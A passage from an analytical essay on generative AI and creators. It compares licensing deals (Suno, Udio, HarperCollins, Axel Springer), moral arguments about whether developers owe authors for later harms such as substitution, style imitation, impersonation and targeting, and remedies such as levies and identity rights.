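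A song that can't leave Udio can't take a share of the streaming services' royalty pool, although people may still listen to it instead of a Warner or Universal record. A song downloaded from Suno can go onto a streaming service the same day. Universal's deal therefore limits market dilution, while Warner's allows more of it and gives Warner a share of Suno's revenue. That is better for Warner's finances than for unsigned musicians, who compete with the same songs and get nothing from Suno.

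Suno has since changed its models as promised. On 9 September 2026 it released v6, a family of three models, and said it would retire all its earlier ones (Constantin, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, 2026). BMG, a music company that is suing Anthropic over lyrics, and Believe, a distributor for independent artists, supplied recordings and songs for v6. Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, said that v6 contains no data from Universal or Sony (ArtistDirect, *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs*, 2026). Suno also plans to sell fan remixes (The Rundown AI, *Suno launches v6 with music partners and plans paid fan remixes*, 2026).

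Retiring the old models goes much further than the Anthropic settlement, in which the judge refused to consider deleting any models, but it doesn't withdraw songs that people have already made and released. The new model, v6, may also still depend partly on the old ones, because Suno trained it on users' preferences as well as licensed music. Those preferences presumably include reactions to songs from the old models, which the record companies say Suno trained on their recordings without permission.

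Leaving out Universal's recordings also doesn't prevent v6 from producing something close to a Universal artist's style, because a model can learn a genre's conventions from Warner's catalogue. The announced terms protect voices and names, which an outsider can recognise, but don't forbid a song that merely sounds like someone's work.

### Limits on text in book and news licences

Licences for books tend to restrict quotation. The HarperCollins licence for non-fiction titles limited the model's output to 200 consecutive words or 5 per cent of a book's text. The word limit stops a user from reading a chapter in one answer. The percentage limit matters if someone extracts a book piece by piece, as researchers did with the first Harry Potter novel, though it still allows 4,000 words from an 80,000-word book. Taylor & Francis's parent company mentioned limits on verbatim extracts when it announced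 that it had sold Microsoft access to its content.

News licences are more likely to allow AI output that substitutes for the original, in return for a fee. OpenAI's agreement with Axel Springer lets ChatGPT summarise articles, including some paywalled ones, if it credits the source and links to the full text. The link may bring some readers back to the publisher. When readers stop at the summary, the publisher gets the licence fee in place of subscription or advertising revenue.

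None of the announced book or news terms restricts new writing in an author's style. Such a term would be hard to enforce because a publisher would have to distinguish imitation from ordinary influence. A developer that pays for good prose probably wants a model that can write more of it. An author considering HarperCollins's $2,500 should therefore assume that the fee also has to cover any competition from the model for as long as it stays in use.

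### Deals against harms

The table compares the deals using only terms the parties have made public. "Paid for" means payment is tied to the harm itself or to users' activity, so a single fee for training doesn't count. "Left out" means the public terms don't address the harm. Private terms may go further.

None of the deals covers targeting. Filters and voice controls might incidentally stop some attacks, such as one that puts hateful words in a singer's own voice. But companies negotiate over uses they can license, and a label can't license the harassment of its artists, so it would have to negotiate a ban instead. A developer's general rules of use may already contain one, but those rules are an agreement between the developer and its users, so the person under attack usually can't enforce them.

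| Deal | Direct substitution | Market dilution | Style imitation | Impersonation | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and book owners | Left out; claims over outputs kept | Left out; claims over past training given up | Left out; claims over past training given up | Left out | Left out |
| Anthropic and music publishers (filters) | Restricted, for the publishers' own lyrics | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |
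| Udio with Universal and Warner | Restricted by filters | Restricted, since songs stay in the service | Partly paid for, if the artist opts in | Restricted to willing artists, who are paid | Left out |
| Suno with Warner | Unclear | Paid for through a revenue share; downloads limited | Partly paid for through the same share | Restricted; artists control names and voices | Left out |
| HarperCollins and a technology company | Restricted by limits on quotation | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |
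| OpenAI and Axel Springer | Paid for, with credit and links | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |

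## Moral arguments for and against counting later harms

A developer can win or settle a lawsuit and still have treated an author unfairly. If Anthropic morally wronged Bartz by training on *The Herd*, she could complain of the copying even if nobody had ever used the model. It is harder to say whether the later thrillers, imitations and fakes add to that complaint.

### Consent that covered readers

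Bartz published *The Herd* for people to read, and she could expect some of them to be writers who would learn from it. *AI Art is Theft* (Goetze 2024) argues that artists who share their work accept the uses that existing customs of sharing allow. Those customs let other artists study a picture and take inspiration from it. No custom covered copying billions of pictures to build a machine that makes more of them, so Goetze thinks developers needed the artists' permission. Goetze compares the artists to Facebook users, who share personal details with friends and not to help the company sell advertising.

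These customs can be quite specific about what others may do with a picture posted online. In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study of queer artists, one participant compared training without consent to tracing another fan artist's drawing, which their community forbids without permission and credit. Yet some fan artists post templates for others to trace.

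On this argument, the copying is wrong whether or not any harm follows. Holding the developer responsible for later harm requires a further principle, that someone who goes beyond what the owner allowed takes on the risk. If you borrow a friend's van to move a sofa and drive it across Europe instead, you should pay for the breakdown in Spain even if you drove carefully. In the same way, a developer that trained without permission would be responsible for any lost sales that the training caused.

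It also matters whose consent counts. In *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026), James McIntyre argues that a website's owner may keep out programs that collect training data, much as a gallery may ban cameras. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, objects that this protects whoever controls the site, and few artists can bargain with a gallery, let alone with Instagram. Meta trains its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, some dating back to 2007, and an artist who leaves those sites loses an audience. The academics whose publisher sold Microsoft access to their research are in much the same position, since the publisher agreed to the deal but the model might replace the academics.

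### Displacement and unfair gain

Developers built their models from novels and drawings, and the people who made those works now compete with the models. Machines have replaced many other workers, but the power loom was not made from the weavers' own cloth. An employee who has to train a replacement is at least paid while doing it. Goetze adds that developers ignored artists' wishes repeatedly and on a vast scale, which damages the artists' self-respect as well as their income. The painter Karla Ortiz says the work that developers took "feels like my identity."

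This explains why the loss feels worse than ordinary competition, but it doesn't show that the developer owes Bartz all of her lost income. Similarly, a weaver whose cloth was used to make a loom couldn't claim a lifetime's wages for the cloth.

The complaint about unfair gain predates ChatGPT. In *Can There be Art Without an Artist?*, Ghosh and Fossas (2022) argued that profits in the art market had moved from artists to the owners of models. Goetze applies John Rawls's principle that inequality is just only if it benefits the people who have least, and argues that image generators do the opposite because they take opportunities from already badly paid artists and enrich companies such as Google and Microsoft. Goetze also adapts John Locke's condition that people may take from a common stock only if they leave "enough and as good" for others. Copying a picture doesn't use it up, but Goetze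 thinks the generators' speed and scale leave too little of the market for everyone else.

Gaining from other people's work is not wrong in itself. Book reviewers, for example, don't owe novelists a share of their fees. The developer seems to have gained unfairly because it copied whole books for their good prose and could have paid for them. That unfairness supports a payment based on what the developer saved or earned. But it would exist even if Bartz had lost no sales, so it is a poor reason to make the developer pay for the sales she did lose.

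### Human learners, readers and genres

Judge Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren can also be made as a moral argument. Bartz presumably learned from other thriller writers and now competes with them, and nobody thinks she owes them anything. Bozenhard replies that people are responsible for how they use one another's work. Critics can praise James Joyce for what he made of the *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*, or ask a plagiarist for an explanation, but a model can't deserve praise or blame. Bozenhard calls this "inspirational responsibility" and thinks models' lack of it is a reason to restrict machine training but not human learning.

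The difficulty is that people build models and people publish their output. The engineers who chose the training books can explain their choice, and so can someone who sells a thriller the model wrote. Bozenhard replies that responsibility may then be spread too widely, but that only makes it hard to assign. McIntyre tries another distinction, that people have a right to freedom of thought and models don't, but doubts that creators have such broad rights over learning in the first place.

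Goetze's point about scale seems more persuasive. Artists tolerate imitators partly because each one works slowly and takes little, and a custom that grew up under those conditions needn't extend to a machine. University of Akron's *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can't You?* separately objects that if learning excused any download, every reader could use the same excuse. That is a good argument against building a library from pirate sites, but it doesn't apply to books a developer bought.

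Readers' interests are also at stake. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI-written books left readers somewhat better off, and a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) in the publishers' lyrics case describes generative AI as an engine of human expression. An article in Lawfare goes further, arguing that if a model can write a poem for about a cent, the law no longer needs to protect writers from competition so that they can recover their costs. But a person who spends a year on a novel still has a year's costs to recover. If such people gave up, readers would lose the books they would have written.

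One argument for counting later harms is that they could mean less creative work in the future, but so far this is a forecast. When Reimers and Waldfogel counted, human authors were still releasing about as many books as before. Silk (2025), a philosopher, points out that fewer people might make a living from art while more people made it for themselves, and that this need not leave art worse off. *Copyright and Attention Scarcity* suggests a reply, which is that modest limits on near-duplicates of existing work may help readers because their time is limited. That would justify some protection against close copies and sequels, but hardly against every new book in the same genre.

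*Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* criticises the idea that a new work does harm just because it is in the same genre. This is right as a moral point, since Bartz never had a claim on people who like thrillers. But she can still object if a rival gained its advantage by using her books without permission.

### The author whose books were never used

Suppose a novelist's first thriller came out last month, too late for any developer to have trained on it. AI-written thrillers take sales from her just as they do from Bartz. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that losses on Amazon rose with the number of AI-written books in a genre, but they didn't separate authors whose work was in the training data from those whose work wasn't. If both novelists lose the same sales to the same books, it is hard to see how training on *The Herd* explains Bartz's loss.

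Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, tested this directly for pictures by generating an image and then working out what the model would have produced, from the same random starting point, if it had never been trained on a particular artist's work. Training a new model without each artist in turn would have cost far too much, so they built a generator that averages the predictions of several smaller models, each trained on a different part of the training collection. To remove an artist, they switched off every smaller model trained on that artist's pictures.

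This needs few models. Twelve are enough for the 744 artists in one example, because each artist's work can go to a different set of six, and there are 924 such sets. Switching off the six models trained on one artist's work always leaves at least one model trained on every other artist's work, because no two artists share the same six.

For each artist s, Dai and Gifford then measured the distance d(y, yₛ) between the original image y and the alternative image yₛ, made without that artist. They call the largest of these distances the counterfactual radius. A small radius means that no single artist mattered much.

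They built 24 such generators, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, and the average radius shrank as the collections grew. This held whether they left out one image, all the photographs of one person or everything by one artist. In a generator trained on 1,336 artworks, removing Robert Campin's paintings substantially changed an image that resembled one of them. In another, trained on 50,000, an image resembling a landscape by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones hardly changed when they removed all of his work. To check that their unusual design wasn't responsible, they also trained 1,282 ordinary models from scratch on small sets of simple images, and found the same pattern.

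Commercial generators learn from up to a billion images, so the effect is probably stronger in them, although Dai and Gifford note that such models still produce a near-copy about once in a million images. Their tests of generators that take text prompts used photographs of faces. They don't report asking for a picture in a named artist's style after removing that artist's work, which is the case that would interest Sarah Andersen. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) says it is an open question whether language models behave the same way. Dai and Gifford suspect that other kinds of model might, because they think the cause is repetition in the data. A model can learn the same thing from many works, so it can do without any one of them.

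Dai and Gifford's results do not show that the artists contributed nothing. They removed one artist at a time, which leaves open what happens when a large group is removed at once. In Yavuz (2026), *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Dai says that there would be no model without the artworks. The European Parliament's *Technological Aspects of Generative AI in the Context of Copyright* (2025) likewise finds that models depend on their training data even when nobody can trace an output to its sources.

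A bank clerk who takes one cent from each of a million accounts gains $10,000, though no customer would notice the loss. The clerk can't excuse this by telling each customer that their cent made no difference, because the clerk took all the cents. A developer similarly copies all the books in one project, so the fair comparison is with a world without that project, not one where only *The Herd* was left out. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no noticeable difference alone. His examples involve many people who each do a little, so the argument applies more easily to the developer, since one company did all of it. Dai remarks to Yavuz that, if training is infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is", and under a moral rule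 with that result, developers would gain by taking more.

The joint contribution argument has limits. The clerk owes each customer a cent, and by the same reasoning the developer owes Bartz a small share of the project's gains, not the price of every sale she lost to AI-written thrillers. To hold the developer responsible for those lost sales, the copied authors would have to show that without their books as a group, there would have been fewer AI-written thrillers or worse ones. If a developer could have done as well with licensed and out-of-copyright books, the authors would have faced the same competition anyway. Suno's v6, for example, was trained on licensed music and still competes with unsigned musicians. Evidence that training on books makes models better writers suggests that the copied novels together caused some of the lost sales, but nobody knows how many.

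This reply doesn't help the newcomer, because she contributed nothing. Bartz therefore has two complaints, and the objection works only against the second. First, as a contributor, she can ask for a share of the developer's gain, which the newcomer can't. Second, as a novelist whose trade is changing, she has lost sales, but so has the newcomer. Sag doubts that individual rights suit collective harms, which applies to the second complaint and much less to the first.

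### Four harms, taken separately

A model can reproduce pages of *The Herd* only because it learned from text of the novel, so the newcomer has no matching complaint. A person who memorised the novel and wrote it out for paying customers would also wrong Bartz, so the comparison with human learners doesn't help the developer either. She didn't agree to that by publishing the novel. A short plot summary is much less serious, because readers have always told others what happens in books.

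Style imitation is harder to judge. If someone fine-tunes a model on all of Bartz's novels to attract her fans, the imitation depends on her books and she bears most of the harm. The arguments from consent and unfair gain support her. But a person could write the same imitation without a model, and most people would consider that slightly shameless at worst. The case against a general model is even weaker. Dai told Yavuz that a model might produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* without being trained on Hockney's originals, by learning from parodies and other traces of the painting. Hockney could then object to the imitation, but not to the use of his own pictures.

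Impersonation rarely depends on training on the person's work, and it would be just as wrong without that training. The arguments in developers' favor don't excuse the fake guides sold under Jane Friedman's name, because readers gain nothing from a false byline and Friedman can object to it without claiming to own a genre. The developer shares the blame mainly when it builds a product around the person being impersonated, as Grammarly did with its experts and Lovo with its voice clones.

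The arguments differ most in strength when the harm is targeting. The consent argument is at its strongest, because no cartoonist posts a comic on the understanding that strangers may turn it into Nazi propaganda. The unfair-gain argument barely applies, because a developer earns almost nothing from harassment. If a model could draw Andersen's character in such a scene only because it had learned from her comics, the developer would have made her supply the means of her own abuse, which seems worse than costing her a sale. If the attacker needed only a name and a fluent model, the developer is at fault for careless safeguards, regardless of whose work it copied.

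### Matching remedies to reasons

If the wrong is a lack of consent, the remedy is to ask, and a single fee for everything may not be enough. *Yes, But Not Always* (2026) calls for "nuanced opt-in", and its title suggests that creators may accept some uses of a work and refuse others. Currier (2026), in *How ‘learnrights’ would compensate creators for AI model training*, points to a proposed new right to payment for creators when developers train on their work. Sag (2026), in *Copyright’s Jagged Frontier*, would start with outputs instead, by having developers filter what their models produce. Licensing could grow from that filtering, on the model of YouTube's Content ID, which finds copyrighted material in uploaded videos and lets its owner block it or take the advertising money. Such schemes suit songs, characters and books with a known owner. In his court brief, Sag says that licensing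 content at the scale of the whole internet is impossible. Even if Bartz refused a licence, the rival thrillers would still appear.

A levy suits joint contribution better because nobody has to trace an output to a book. In *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023), the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben proposed a levy on AI companies to finance social and cultural funds for human authors. Many European countries already charge a similar levy on devices that can copy music and films. Payments to individuals would be small. If a levy raised $100 million a year, dividing it equally among half a million books would pay $200 a book. Goetze objects that royalties would not address lost opportunities. That is true of a payment per book, but a fund can also support writers whose books no developer used.

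Labels help buyers who care who made a work. Geddes (2026) proposes that Congress require AI outputs to carry a record of the copyrighted works behind them, so that people who like a style can find its originators. This would be difficult, because Dai and Gifford's results imply that an accurate record for most images would list the whole training collection. A record of sources could work for a model fine-tuned on one author. A label saying only that a book contains AI-written text would not require tracing the works behind it. Amazon already collects that information from self-publishers and could show it to buyers.

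The moral argument against impersonation supports a right over one's identity that doesn't depend on copyright or on whether a model was trained on one's work. The NO FAKES Act would create such a right for voices and faces, but the argument applies to false bylines too. A right over identity would also help with some targeting, such as an abusive recording in a cloned voice, but not with hateful cartoons in Andersen's style.

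*ARTificial* (2024) argues that copyright is the wrong tool for dealing with generative AI. That is plainly true for the newcomer with the first thriller, who needs the kind of help that other displaced workers need. Ireland has tried one version of this, paying 2,000 artists €325 a week since 2022. The government designed the scheme to help the arts recover from the pandemic, but it pays artists regardless of what caused their losses or who used their work. For the same reason, it wouldn't settle Bartz's other complaint, because she could receive such an income and still fairly ask why nobody sought her permission.
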